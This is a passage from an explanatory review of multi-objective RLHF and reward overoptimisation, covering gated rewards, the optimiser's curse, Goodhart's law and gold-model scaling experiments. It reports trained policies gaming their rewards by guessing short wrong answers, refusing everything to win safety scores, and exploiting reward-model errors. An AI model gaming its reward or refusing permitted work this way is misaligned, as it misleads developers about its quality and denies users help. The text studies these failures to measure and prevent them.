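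The evidence for AMRP has two weaknesses. First, the main results come from single runs, and accuracy is only 4.8 points higher than before training, though it is 23 points higher than with equal weights. Second, the settings in the main table gave the highest average accuracy of all those the team tried on the same test problems, and two of the other settings left the policy slightly less accurate than before training.

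AMRP also assumes that the lagging reward is the one that needs attention, since it uses no information about which quality matters most. In the mathematics experiment, the lagging score was accuracy, which was also what the developers cared about. If a minor style score had lagged instead, AMRP would have moved weight away from accuracy. Developers can build in a preference, but they must then decide in advance which reward matters most.

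### Crediting brevity only when the answer is correct

Li and colleagues make that decision explicit with a gate. Their method, Trust-Anchored Gating (TAG), pays the auxiliary reward only when the answer also earns the primary one:

reward = primary × (1 + λ × auxiliary) / (1 + λ)

With λ = 1, a correct and short answer earns 1, a correct but long answer earns 0.5, and any wrong answer earns 0. In the earlier example, the shortcut now earns an average of 0.10 and the intended action earns 0.505. A second theorem shows that, in the small model, GRPO then moves towards the intended action from any starting point if ρ > 0 and η < 1.

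The partial credit for long correct answers is essential. The team also tried rewarding only answers that were both correct and short. That rule gives no credit for brevity alone either, but the policy still learned to guess in nine tokens because long correct solutions received no reward.

TAG reached a pass@4 of 0.581 in the brevity test, compared with 0.220 for equal weights, and its responses were 44% shorter than those from correctness-only training. However, about 37% of its responses were short and wrong, compared with 8% under correctness-only training.

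The method also worked for programming, where the auxiliary reward was for code that ran in under 60 milliseconds. On 185 new problems, Qwen3-4B had a pass@4 of 0.459 before training. After training, its pass@4 was 0.595 with TAG, 0.593 with correctness-only training and 0.350 with equal weights.

The advantage was smaller in some other tests. With a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model and a brevity reward, the share of correct answers was 0.579 with equal weights, 0.663 with TAG and 0.708 with the correctness reward alone. On two Llama models, TAG scored 0.657 and 0.627, far below the 0.766 that both reached with the correctness reward alone. A Lagrangian constraint, the technique used in Safe RLHF, also scored above 0.6 on both.

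A gate can also leave a policy with almost no reward to learn from. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account, reports that reward hacking stopped once the developers rewarded other behaviours only in answers that also scored for correctness. Their correctness measure gave partial credit, so enough answers passed the gate. On a task where almost every answer scores zero, the same gate would block nearly all the reward. For such tasks, the account recommends training on example answers first, giving partial credit, or starting with easier problems.

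TAG uses one reward, which Li and colleagues call the anchor, as its gate. To choose it, they train a separate copy of the policy on each reward for 300 steps and measure how far each copy moves from the starting model, using KL divergence per token. The reward that causes the least movement becomes the anchor, because an exploitable reward should pull the policy towards behaviour that the starting model almost never produced. Correctness became the anchor in every experiment, but they acknowledge that a small movement does not prove that a reward matches what people want.

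### What changes with helpfulness and safety

In mathematics and programming, a program can check the primary reward. Helpfulness and safety scores usually come from learned models, which make mistakes, and neither quality is clearly secondary to the other.

The two qualities are also often compatible. A good answer to a harmless question is both helpful and safe, so η is close to 1 and the shortcut has almost no advantage (0.005 when η = 0.95 and ρ = 0.9). They conflict more for dangerous requests, where a refusal reliably earns the safety reward and full help does not.

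Experiments with learned scores are consistent with this picture but cannot settle it. Fang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with a helpfulness model and a harmlessness model. The parameter changes that would raise each reward mostly pointed in similar directions, and both scores rose during training. Yuan and colleagues used ArmoRM's scores for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, which are strongly correlated. On Qwen3-4B-Instruct, AMRP averaged 79.50, barely above the 78.92 for equal weights. In both studies, the reward models used for training also scored the final policies, so the results don't show whether people would see an improvement.

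Developers already use gates in safety training. OpenAI's safe-completion method multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score, each between 0 and 1. If both scores were either 0 or 1, the product would reward only joint success, like the rule that failed in the brevity test. Joint success is easier to reach here because the scores are graded and safe alternatives count as helpful.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* provides the strongest evidence for this kind of gate in its human evaluation. Reviewers compared two models that differed only in their safety training, using 2,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%. The study did not include a model trained on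 the sum of the two scores, so it does not isolate the effect of multiplying them.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes a gate with fixed limits. The reward is normally a helpfulness score, but it is capped at −10 if a safety classifier marks the answer or its reasoning as unsafe, or at −5 if the classifier detects a refusal. A harmful answer with a helpfulness score of 4 therefore gets a reward of −10 if the classifier detects the harm and 4 if it doesn't.

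*AUDITPLAN* (2026) tries to make it harder for a policy to earn reward for answers that are safe by accident. The policy writes a plan before it answers. In the basic reward, a safe answer earns 2 points if the plan is correct and loses 0.5 if the plan is wrong. A policy that refuses everything without recognising the actual threat would therefore lose points. Because the reward depends on the plan, the developer now needs a reliable way to check it.

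A learned safety score is a weaker gate than a mathematics checker. In the human audit for *Jev-as-a-Reward*, reviewers checked flagged answers that a safety judge had confidently passed and found 13.3% of them harmful. Those answers would earn full credit for helpfulness if such a judge were the gate.

Li and colleagues' method of choosing an anchor could also fail here, because it detects behaviour that was rare in the starting model, and many chat models already refuse often. In the small model, a policy trained to always choose one action has a KL divergence of −ln(p), where p is that action's original probability. This is only about 1.2 for refusals that began at 30%, but 6.9 for a behaviour that began at 0.1%. The test could therefore select a safety score that the policy can satisfy by refusing everything.

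## Why does a policy's score under its training reward overstate its quality?

A policy that refuses everything or guesses every answer is easy to spot by reading its output. A less obvious problem is that even when training improves a policy, the training reward usually overstates the improvement.

For any answer,

training reward = true quality + error

The reward for an answer is the answer's quality plus an error, which is positive if the reward overrates the answer and negative if it underrates it. Training favours a high total, whether it comes from quality or from error. After training, the policy's answers are on average both better and more overrated, and the average reward has risen by the sum of the two changes.

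### Best-of-16 in numbers

Suppose the quality of a policy's answers to a prompt follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Suppose also that the reward's errors follow the same distribution and are independent of quality. The reward, which is the sum of quality and error, then has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41.

The largest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 1.77. The reward has a standard deviation of 1.41, so the answer it ranks highest out of 16 has an average reward of 1.77 × 1.41, or about 2.50. Quality and error vary equally, so each accounts for half of that. On average, the chosen answer is 1.25 better than a typical one, and the reward overstates its quality by another 1.25.

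Suppose another evaluator, whose errors also have a variance of 1, scores the chosen answers. If its errors are independent of the training reward's, they average out to zero over many prompts, and its average score gives the true gain of 1.25. If its errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the training reward's, it overrates the answers by half as much as the training reward does.

| Measured by | Average gain from best-of-16 |
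|---|---|
| Training reward | 2.50 |
| Evaluator whose errors correlate 0.5 with the reward's | 1.87 |
| Evaluator with independent errors | 1.25 |
| True quality | 1.25 |

The independent evaluator gives a better estimate here only because nobody used it to select the answers. On a randomly chosen answer, it is no more accurate than the training reward.

### The general formula

Write σ_Q² for the variance of quality and σ_E² for the variance of the reward's error. With normal distributions, the expected quality of an answer rises in a straight line with its reward. The slope of that line is the covariance of quality and reward divided by the variance of the reward. When quality and error are independent, the covariance is σ_Q² and the variance of the reward is σ_Q² + σ_E², so

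true gain = reward gain × σ_Q² / (σ_Q² + σ_E²)

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) derives this formula and describes optimisation as divided between quality and noise in proportion to their variances. The real share of the reward gain is 80% when the error variance is 0.25 and 20% when it is 4.

For another evaluator, whose errors have a standard deviation of σ_F and a correlation of ρ with the reward's errors, the same reasoning gives

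measured gain = reward gain × (σ_Q² + ρ · σ_E · σ_F) / (σ_Q² + σ_E²)

Stronger selection increases the overstatement. Best-of-1,000 raises the reward by about 4.58 and quality by about 2.29, so half of the gain is still real, but the overstatement has grown from 1.25 to 2.29. The overstatement grows slowly with n because the expected maximum of n standard normal draws is at most √(2 ln n), a bound that *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses to analyse best-of-n.

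Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty divides the reward gain between quality and error in the same way. In this example, the optimal policy reweights the reference policy by exp(r/β), which raises average quality by σ_Q²/β and average error by σ_E²/β. When β and both variances are 1, quality and error each rise by 1, and the reward rises by 2. Doubling β halves all three increases, so a larger KL penalty reduces the overstatement and the real improvement by the same proportion.

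### The optimiser's curse

Decision analysts described this problem long before RLHF. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that when a person estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate, that estimate tends to be too high, even if each estimate is unbiased before the selection. In one example, three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate is unbiased with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the person expects to gain 0.85 on average but gains nothing.

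The disappointment is smaller when the options' true values differ, because the option with the highest estimate is then more often the best one. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their simulated figures did not change this pattern.

Smith and Winkler propose discounting each estimate according to how noisy it is. In the best-of-16 example, this halves the reward gain. But the discount depends on the variances of quality and error, which a developer can't learn from the reward alone.

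Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, tested a formula of this kind on language models that rewrite their own instructions. Each loop keeps a rewrite if it scores better than the current instruction on a small set of test questions. With 16 questions, the first round of accepted rewrites appeared to gain 9.1 percentage points more than they gained on held-out questions. The formula, with settings from a separate pilot, gave 9.0. It was much less reliable for individual combinations of model and task, so a discount that is right on average can still be badly wrong for a particular policy. The formula gave 5.9 points for one combination where the overstatement was 1.9, and 7.0 for another where it was 12.9.

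### When quality stalls or falls

In the example so far, quality always rises with the reward, only more slowly. Gao and colleagues point out that noise of this kind cannot explain why quality sometimes falls during optimisation, as it did in their experiments. Other kinds of error can explain such a fall.

The reward model's errors may be heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than under a normal distribution. An extremely high reward then usually comes from one enormous error rather than exceptional quality. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that, with such errors, some policies can earn arbitrarily high rewards while staying arbitrarily close to the starting model and being no better than it.

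A KL penalty gives little protection because a policy can raise its average reward by giving an overrated answer only occasionally. Suppose the starting model gives an answer one time in a million, and the reward overrates it by 10,000 points. A policy that gives this answer one time in a thousand, and otherwise answers as before, gains about 10 points of average reward at a KL divergence of only about 0.006.

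Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in the two reward models they examined, which had 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They also searched for text that the larger model scores extremely highly. A policy that used the best text they found in 1% of its answers would raise its average reward by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of about 13. A reward with fixed limits, such as a score between 0 and 1, rules out this failure.

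Errors can also depend on quality. If c is the covariance between them, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, show that the real share of a large reward becomes

(σ_Q² + c) / (σ_Q² + σ_E² + 2c)

They assume that quality varies more than error, which keeps this share positive. Without that assumption, the share can be negative. If quality has a variance of 1, error has a variance of 4 and c is −1.5, best-of-16 raises the reward by 2.50, as in the first example, but quality falls by about 0.62 instead of rising by 1.25.

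A developer would probably notice that reward model before using it, since it scores the worse answer higher in most pairs. A reward model that is accurate for ordinary answers but wrong for rare ones is harder to notice. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model whose training data contain only cases where longer answers are better. The model learns that longer is always better, and optimisation then produces answers so long that extra length no longer improves them.

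*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) calculates the effect exactly for a toy problem with a small set of possible outputs. The average true reward starts at 0.31, and best-of-n raises it to about 0.68. But as n grows towards 4,096, selection concentrates on one overrated output and the true reward approaches 0.10. The proxy reward never falls, because a larger n cannot lower its expected maximum.

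Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak version, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong version, in which it does harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example of the strong version in which errors are heavy-tailed and largest for the worst answers, and quality falls towards its minimum as the reward rises. The reward curve looks much the same under the weak and strong versions.

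### Why new prompts do not remove the bias

Developers often score a policy on prompts it did not see in training. This catches a policy that has merely memorised good answers to the training prompts, and it works well when the scoring is accurate and the only problem is a small sample.

The loops that Hu and Tang studied are of this kind, since an answer to a test question is either right or wrong. When the loops reused 16 questions, the final score exceeded accuracy on held-out questions by 13 to 20 points. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Scoring the first and final instructions on 64 questions that the loop had never used removed the average bias, although individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

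The error in a learned reward is in the scoring function, so testing on new prompts doesn't remove it. The same is true of the cost model in HC-RLHF's safety test. More prompts reduce the sampling noise in the average score, but not this error. In the first example, best-of-16 tested on 10,000 new prompts would show an average reward gain of 2.50 with a standard error below 0.01, but the true gain would still be 1.25.

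*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) describes the same mistake in management research. Analysts fit a model to past data, use it to choose a policy, and then use a model to estimate the policy's benefit. Of 55 papers that reported a policy's benefit, 53 evaluated it this way.

Some analysts split the data and train one model to choose the policy and another to evaluate it. Bastani and colleagues show that this removes errors due to chance, but not errors that both models make. If both use the same oversimplified equation, for instance, they can overrate the same decisions. Good accuracy on past data does not prevent this, because the new policy makes decisions that are rare in that data.

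One test of the usual method simulated the placement of refugees in cities so that no placement rule could beat random assignment. The method still estimated employment gains of around 60%. Real placement rules can still work. After seeing the critique, researchers behind one of them established gains with a method that does not rely on a predictive model. For RLHF, the result suggests that scoring a policy with a fresh reward model trained on new comparisons may still overstate its quality, since the new model can repeat the old one's errors.

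### Several scores rising together

A multi-objective reward model scores a policy on several objectives. If the scores for helpfulness, correctness and coherence all rise during training, they can look like three separate confirmations that the policy has improved.

A training reward might average three scores, each equal to the answer's quality plus an independent error, where quality and each error have variance 1. Choosing the best of 16 answers by this reward raises the reward by about 2.04 on average but true quality by only 1.53. Each of the three scores also rises by 2.04, so all three overstate the gain by the same 0.51. This happens because selection favors answers that the three scores together overrate. A fourth score with an equally large, independent error, left out of the reward, would rise by the correct 1.53 on average.

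Averaging helped in this example, since optimising a single score would have raised it by 2.50 and quality by 1.25. The benefit shrinks when the scores' errors are correlated. At a correlation of 0.5, each score rises by 2.28 and quality by 1.37. The figures would differ for real attributes, which measure partly different qualities, but training pushes every score upwards, so successful optimisation raises them all whether or not the answers are better.

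### Objective mismatch

Lambert and Calandra (2023) described a wider version of the problem in *The Alignment Ceiling* and called it objective mismatch. The reward model, the policy and the final evaluation each have a different objective, but it is easy to assume that success on one carries over to the next.

Lambert and Calandra took the term from an older branch of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a model of its environment and plans with it. The most accurate model does not always lead to the best behaviour there, but the environment's true reward shows when this happens. RLHF has no such environment and uses a reward model in its place, so a rising reward looks like success at the task.

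They observe that engineers commonly treat a rising reward as a sign that the model is improving, although nobody has proved that the reward tracks later evaluations. They also note that teams spend extra compute searching for stable runs in which the reward rises. In the formula above, choosing among runs by their reward is another round of selection, which adds to the overstatement.

They advise studying one part of the process at a time while keeping the evaluation fixed, because the effects of changes to the reward, the policy and the evaluation are otherwise hard to separate. Even human evaluation can repeat the reward's errors, for example if the evaluators trust a confident tone as readily as the people who labelled the training data did.

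### What the training reward is good for

The training reward is the right measure when the question is about the reward itself. If a researcher claims that a new algorithm finds policies with higher reward than PPO does, the comparison should use the reward that both algorithms optimise. Scores from another evaluator would depend both on how well each algorithm optimises and on how good the reward is.

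The training reward is also useful for debugging. If it stays flat, the learning rate may be wrong, or the policy may never produce an answer that receives any reward. If one component falls while the total rises, as accuracy did in the mathematics runs that Yuan and colleagues described, the developer has found a conflict between the rewards. A falling component is more informative than a rising one because training was meant to raise it.

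Researchers can also legitimately use these scores to compare trade-offs. A policy is on the Pareto front if no other policy in the comparison does at least as well on every score and better on at least one. Researchers train policies with different weights, plot their scores and see which method's front lies further out. They often summarise a front by its hypervolume, the size of the region between its policies' scores and a chosen reference point. For policies that score (0.8, 0.4) and (0.5, 0.7), with the reference point at (0, 0), the covered area is 0.47. If two methods use the same reward models, prompts and reference point, the one with the larger hypervolume reaches better combinations of those scores.

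A larger gain in the training reward doesn't show which method gives better answers. Suppose method A raises the reward by 2.5 and half of that gain reflects better answers, while method B raises it by 2.0 and 80% does. A has the higher reward, but B has improved quality more, by 1.6 compared with 1.25. The reward ranks two methods correctly when they exploit its errors to a similar extent, and checking whether they do requires a reference evaluator.

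| Claim | Is the training reward enough? |
|---|---|
| One algorithm raises the chosen scores more than another | Yes |
| The higher scores carry over to new prompts | Yes, if the prompts are new |
| One method reaches better combinations of the scores | Yes, with the same reward models, prompts and reference point |
| The policy's answers are more helpful or less harmful | No |
| One method's answers are better than another's | No |

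### How multi-objective papers score their policies

*Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) introduces an optimiser called PAMA and compares it with a fixed weighted sum and an earlier gradient method. The team trained GPT-2 to write long, positive film reviews, a larger GPT-2 to write long, funny text, and Llama-2 7B to give harmless answers that were as long as possible. The evidence is a set of curves for the scores being optimised, and PAMA's are generally higher and steadier.

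These curves are good evidence of how well PAMA optimises its scores, and the length score measures length exactly. But the paper concludes that PAMA offers a solution for aligning language models with several human values, and the experiments don't test that. Nobody checked whether readers found the jokes funny, and few people want every answer to be as long as possible. The proof that PAMA converges also covers only the chosen objectives, regardless of what they measure.

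The claims in *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) fit its metric better, because they are mostly about optimisation and compute, which the training rewards can support. Its method, MAESTRO, trains one policy to follow weights written in the prompt, such as 80% harmless and 20% helpful. During training, it focuses on the weights where the policy currently performs worst. The paper compares Pareto fronts by hypervolume and finds that MAESTRO's is the best on most tasks, with the largest gains at weights that other methods leave undertrained. MAESTRO needed 8.95 GPU hours, less than half as many as any alternative. The paper's settings also list held-out reward models, which could test whether the advantage holds under a different scorer.

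*APEX* (2026) trains image-generating models on four rewards. It calculates hypervolume from training batches to compare versions of its method, and uses a test set to check how the Pareto front develops. The test set can show whether progress is limited to the training prompts. It would reveal errors in the rewards only if models other than the training rewards scored the images.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used both kinds of evaluation in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*. Their method, GAPO, computes a gradient for each reward, rescales the gradients and combines them into one update. They trained Mistral-7B with the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF, then scored its responses to new prompts with the same two models. The table shows some of the scores, where harmlessness is the cost with its sign reversed. GAPO's two versions, p = 1 and p = 2, differ in how strongly they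 rescale the gradients.

| Policy | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 2.33 | 1.78 | 2.06 |
| Trained only for harmlessness | −7.21 | 13.05 | 2.92 |
| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 | 3.42 |
| GAPO, p = 1 | 7.48 | 7.92 | 7.70 |
| GAPO, p = 2 | 7.67 | 6.81 | 7.24 |

GAPO clearly raises both scores. But the average is a poor guide to quality, because the policy trained only for harmlessness refuses most prompts and still has a higher average than the starting model. The comparison also disadvantages Safe RLHF, because it only has to keep cost below a limit. Li and colleagues suspect that the starting model was already close to that limit, and that Safe RLHF therefore soon stopped optimizing for more harmlessness.

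The team then asked GPT-4o, which had not supplied the reward, to compare each policy's answers with the starting model's, using 129 prompts for helpfulness and 83 for harmlessness. GAPO with p = 1 did better than Safe RLHF, which supports the claim that its answers improved. But GPT-4o also rated p = 1 well above p = 2, whereas their scores under the training reward were close, with p = 2 slightly ahead on a second set of prompts (11.23 against 11.19). With so few prompts, GPT-4o's ranking may be wrong, but a developer choosing between the two versions could have decided differently depending on the evaluator.

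Another version, P-GAPO, lets users choose how much weight each quality gets. Li and colleagues used only the training rewards to compare its trade-off curve with those of two other methods. P-GAPO did better than a fixed weighted sum at balanced weights and slightly worse at extreme ones. This result supports a claim about combinations of two scores, but not their broader claim that P-GAPO meets users' specific needs. They acknowledge that researchers have no widely used way to test whether answers reflect the weights a user chose.

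## How fast do the training reward and quality separate in experiments?

Researchers have to grade a policy at many points during training to see when its training reward departs from its quality, and human grading is too expensive for that. In 2022, Gao and colleagues replaced the human graders with a large reward model, and most later experiments have copied their design.

### The gold-model design

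The large model, called the gold reward model, first labels pairs of answers, as a contractor would. The researchers train smaller reward models on those labels, optimise policies against one of them, the proxy, and score the results with the gold model. Because the experiment treats the gold score as the truth, they can measure exactly how far the proxy's scores have drifted from it.

Gao and colleagues used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as better. They trained proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of the pairs and kept the rest for testing. They optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy with PPO or best-of-n, and shifted all scores so that the starting policy averaged zero.

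One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 answers, the one a small proxy scored highest was "A sponge", with 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on the gold model. Out of 100 answers, the highest-scoring one was a description of a tornado, with 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold model. Scores on single prompts are erratic, but averages over many prompts follow smooth curves.

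### Two curves for the gold score

Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimisation as d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The average gold score followed

best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β · ln d)

Here α and β are constants that the team fitted to each experiment (this β is unrelated to the KL penalty). A larger α means faster improvement at the start, and a larger β means an earlier and steeper decline.

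The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gold score is α²/(4β). Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2.

| Answers sampled (n) | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 150 | 4 | 2 | 1.20 |
| about 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| about 22,000 | 9 | 3 | 1.20 |

The peak is nearly flat, so the gold score is the same at 22,000 samples as at 150. The proxy score grew roughly in proportion to d in these experiments, so it would rise by about half over the same range. A developer who saw only the proxy score would conclude that the extra sampling had improved quality.

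The training reward and measured quality separate well before quality peaks. Part of the gap arises because selecting answers by a noisy score overstates their quality, and this part grows from the first step. Gao and colleagues attribute the later decline in quality mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy reward model's training data.

The team chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples. They then extended the experiment to 60,000 samples, and the formula predicted the new gold scores well. The reinforcement learning formula has weaker support. It gives an infinite slope at d = 0, which cannot be right, but the team kept it because the alternatives they tried fitted worse, extrapolated worse, or needed another constant.

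### What changes the speed

As the proxy grew larger, β fell smoothly, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More preference data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance, and training four times on the same comparisons did not help.

The size of the policy mattered less than the team expected. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less. But the gold scores of both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores.

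At any given KL divergence, policies trained with a KL penalty had about the same gold score as policies trained without one, but a higher proxy score. The penalty's effect on the gold score was similar to that of stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

KL divergence is also a poor way to compare methods. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a KL limit that is safe for one method is an unreliable guide to a safe limit for the other.

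### Methods without a separate reward model

Many developers now use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without building a reward model first. It relies on the exact solution to the RLHF objective, in which the best policy multiplies the starting model's probabilities by exp(r/β), where β is now the KL penalty. Read backwards, that solution gives every policy an implied reward:

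implied reward = β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

DPO puts this implied reward into the Bradley–Terry loss and adjusts the policy until it fits the pairs.

The problem also occurs in methods that don't use a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, each with seven strengths of KL penalty. GPT-4 then compared the policies' summaries with those in the dataset. It served as the gold model only for grading, since it had not labelled the training data.

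The win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence grew. Under weak penalties, the 6.9-billion-parameter policies were often at their best after a quarter of one pass through the training data, then got worse as they moved further from the starting model.

The reinforcement learning curve from 2022 fit these win rates with about half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. The best-of-n curve's shape, a quadratic in d (the square root of KL divergence), fit about as well as the reinforcement learning curve. The data support a rise and fall in win rate but don't single out one formula.

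Smaller models over-optimised sooner here, which seems to conflict with the 2022 result on policy size. The results probably differ because a policy trained this way is its own reward model, so a larger policy is also a larger reward model.

### Repeated rounds with fresh labels

A developer can stop partway, collect new preferences on the policy's current answers, train a new reward model and continue. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit. If k equal stages cover a total distance d, the final gold score rises by

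β · d · ln k

Two stages add 0.69βd and four add 1.39βd, so each doubling of the number of stages adds about 0.69βd. The prediction holds if α and β are the same in every stage and the distances covered in each stage sum to the total distance.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy 410 million and most of the proxies 70 million. In each round, the gold model labelled pairs of the latest policy's answers to 1,000 instructions.

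In the first round, the gold score turned negative once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, the gold score stayed positive at that divergence when each round's training restarted from the original model. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a small gap between proxy and gold scores remained after the fourth.

Training each new reward model on the labels from all rounds worked best. Using only the newest labels, or a fixed-size sample from all rounds, gave lower gold scores. When the models were small, averaging the reward models from different rounds did not work as well as pooling the data, although combining them worked much better with 160-million-parameter models.

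Policies that continued training from the previous round over-optimised in the early rounds and did not recover. Their average gold score never rose above zero in rounds three and four. A better reward model may therefore not help a policy that has already learned to exploit the old one. The successful runs restarted the policy each round, so they don't directly test the 2022 formula, but they also show diminishing returns.

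### How much optimisation the data can support

In 2022, nobody had a clean rule for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. Let M be the number of comparisons, K the limit on KL divergence and σ the standard deviation of answer quality. Let p be the chance that any given answer is a candidate for a new prompt. In their mathematical model, the gain in quality is at most

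σ · √( 2 · min( K, ln(1 + 2pM) ) )

Two limits produce this bound. First, a policy within a KL divergence of K from the starting model can raise average quality by at most σ√(2K), even with perfect information about quality. The second limit comes from the data. M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The comparisons give no information about the quality of any other answer, so the most the policy can do is find the best of those 2pM.

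Suppose p is 1%. With 3,000 comparisons, the gain is at most 2.87σ, and allowing a KL divergence above 4.1 cannot raise that limit. With 300,000 comparisons, a hundred times as many, the limit is about 45% higher, at 4.17σ, and allowing a KL divergence above 8.7 cannot raise it further.

The theory treats the quality of each answer as unrelated to that of any other, but real reward models generalise between similar answers. Aouad and colleagues therefore tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The number of comparisons ranged from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n reached on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192.

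For the smallest proxies, a curve in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in those peaks, compared with 99.0% for ln M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. These results clearly favour very slow growth but barely distinguish √(ln M) from ln M. With larger proxies and noise-free labels, statistical tests favoured √(ln M). The fits remained close when the team added enough noise to change about a third of the labels.

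The rule implies that developers should increase the KL limit with the logarithm of the amount of data. They can't calculate the limit from the rule, because p is an idealised quantity that nobody has measured. The team found each peak using gold scores, which developers don't have. The rule is also untested for human preferences and for PPO or GRPO, because all the labels came from the gold model and the team used best-of-n and reweighted samples instead of training a policy.

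### Reward models that write their verdicts

A generative reward model is a language model that reads two answers and writes which one is better, sometimes after reasoning about them. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) studied these models using short stories.

The gold model was Qwen3-32B trained on 21,000 pairs of human-written Reddit stories, with the higher-voted story in each pair labeled as better. It matched the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. Its labels for other pairs then served as training data for smaller judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. During policy training, the policy generated two stories for each prompt, a small judge picked one, and a DPO update made that story more probable.

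The team saved stories every ten steps and rated each version of the policy on an Elo scale, once using the small judge's verdicts and once using the gold model's. In one run, they trained a 4-billion-parameter policy against a reasoning judge of the same size.

| Rated by | Step 320 | Step 460 | Implied chance that the step-460 version wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own reward model | 1808 | 1972 | 72% |
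| Gold model | 803 | 502 | 15% |

The two ratings use separate scales, so 1808 and 803 are not comparable. The changes in the ratings can be compared once they are converted to win probabilities, as in the last column. The later version was clearly better by the standard the policy trained on, but much worse by the gold standard.

The size of the fall is uncertain. The gold rating at step 320 was the highest of the run, so the optimiser's curse has probably inflated it. The rating also fluctuated late in training, dropping from 577 at step 450 to 502 at step 460. But even 577 was more than 200 points below the peak.

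With 4-billion-parameter reasoning judges, larger policies peaked sooner. The 8-billion-parameter policy reached its highest gold rating around step 130, while the two smallest were still near their best at the end of training. Gao and colleagues found in 2022 that policy size hardly mattered, but they compared peaks by KL divergence rather than training steps, and a larger policy may reach the same KL divergence in fewer steps.

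### Does a good benchmark score vouch for the training reward?

Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy on fixed pairs of answers. In theory, this accuracy could predict how much of a reward gain is real. Suppose the reward is quality plus independent error and both follow normal distributions, as in the best-of-16 example. If s is the share of the reward gain that reflects better answers, then

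accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(√s) / π

In that example s was 50%, which corresponds to an accuracy of 75%. An accuracy of 90% would mean about 90% of the gain was real. A developer could then get the discount directly from a benchmark.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, derived this relationship in another form and tested it. They trained ten reward models on the same data, flipping a different share of the labels for each. They used each model in turn as the gold model and the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairings. For each pairing, they measured the gain in gold score from optimising the proxy as a percentage of the gain from optimising the gold model directly. For example, gains of 1.5 and 2.0 would give 75%.

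The rank correlation between accuracy on RewardBench and this fraction was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. More accurate proxies were usually better, but some pairings with similar accuracy gave very different results. As optimisation continued, the gold score hardly fell when one reward model was the standard, but it fell for nearly every proxy when another was. The formula cannot produce a fall because it is based on the assumption that the errors keep the same pattern however far optimisation goes.

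Malik and colleagues found a sharper difference between best-of-n and PPO. They had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers from the same policy, on tests that included mathematics, coding and factual questions. Each reward model's average result across the tests was compared with its score on RewardBench 2, and the correlation was 0.87. With PPO, reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced about equally good policies, if they were built from the same line of models as the policy and trained on prompts like those used in PPO. The researchers call accuracy necessary but not sufficient for good RLHF.

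The difference makes sense because PPO changes the policy, so the reward model soon scores kinds of answers that no benchmark contained. Best-of-n picks from answers that the starting policy already gives, which are likely to resemble those in a benchmark.

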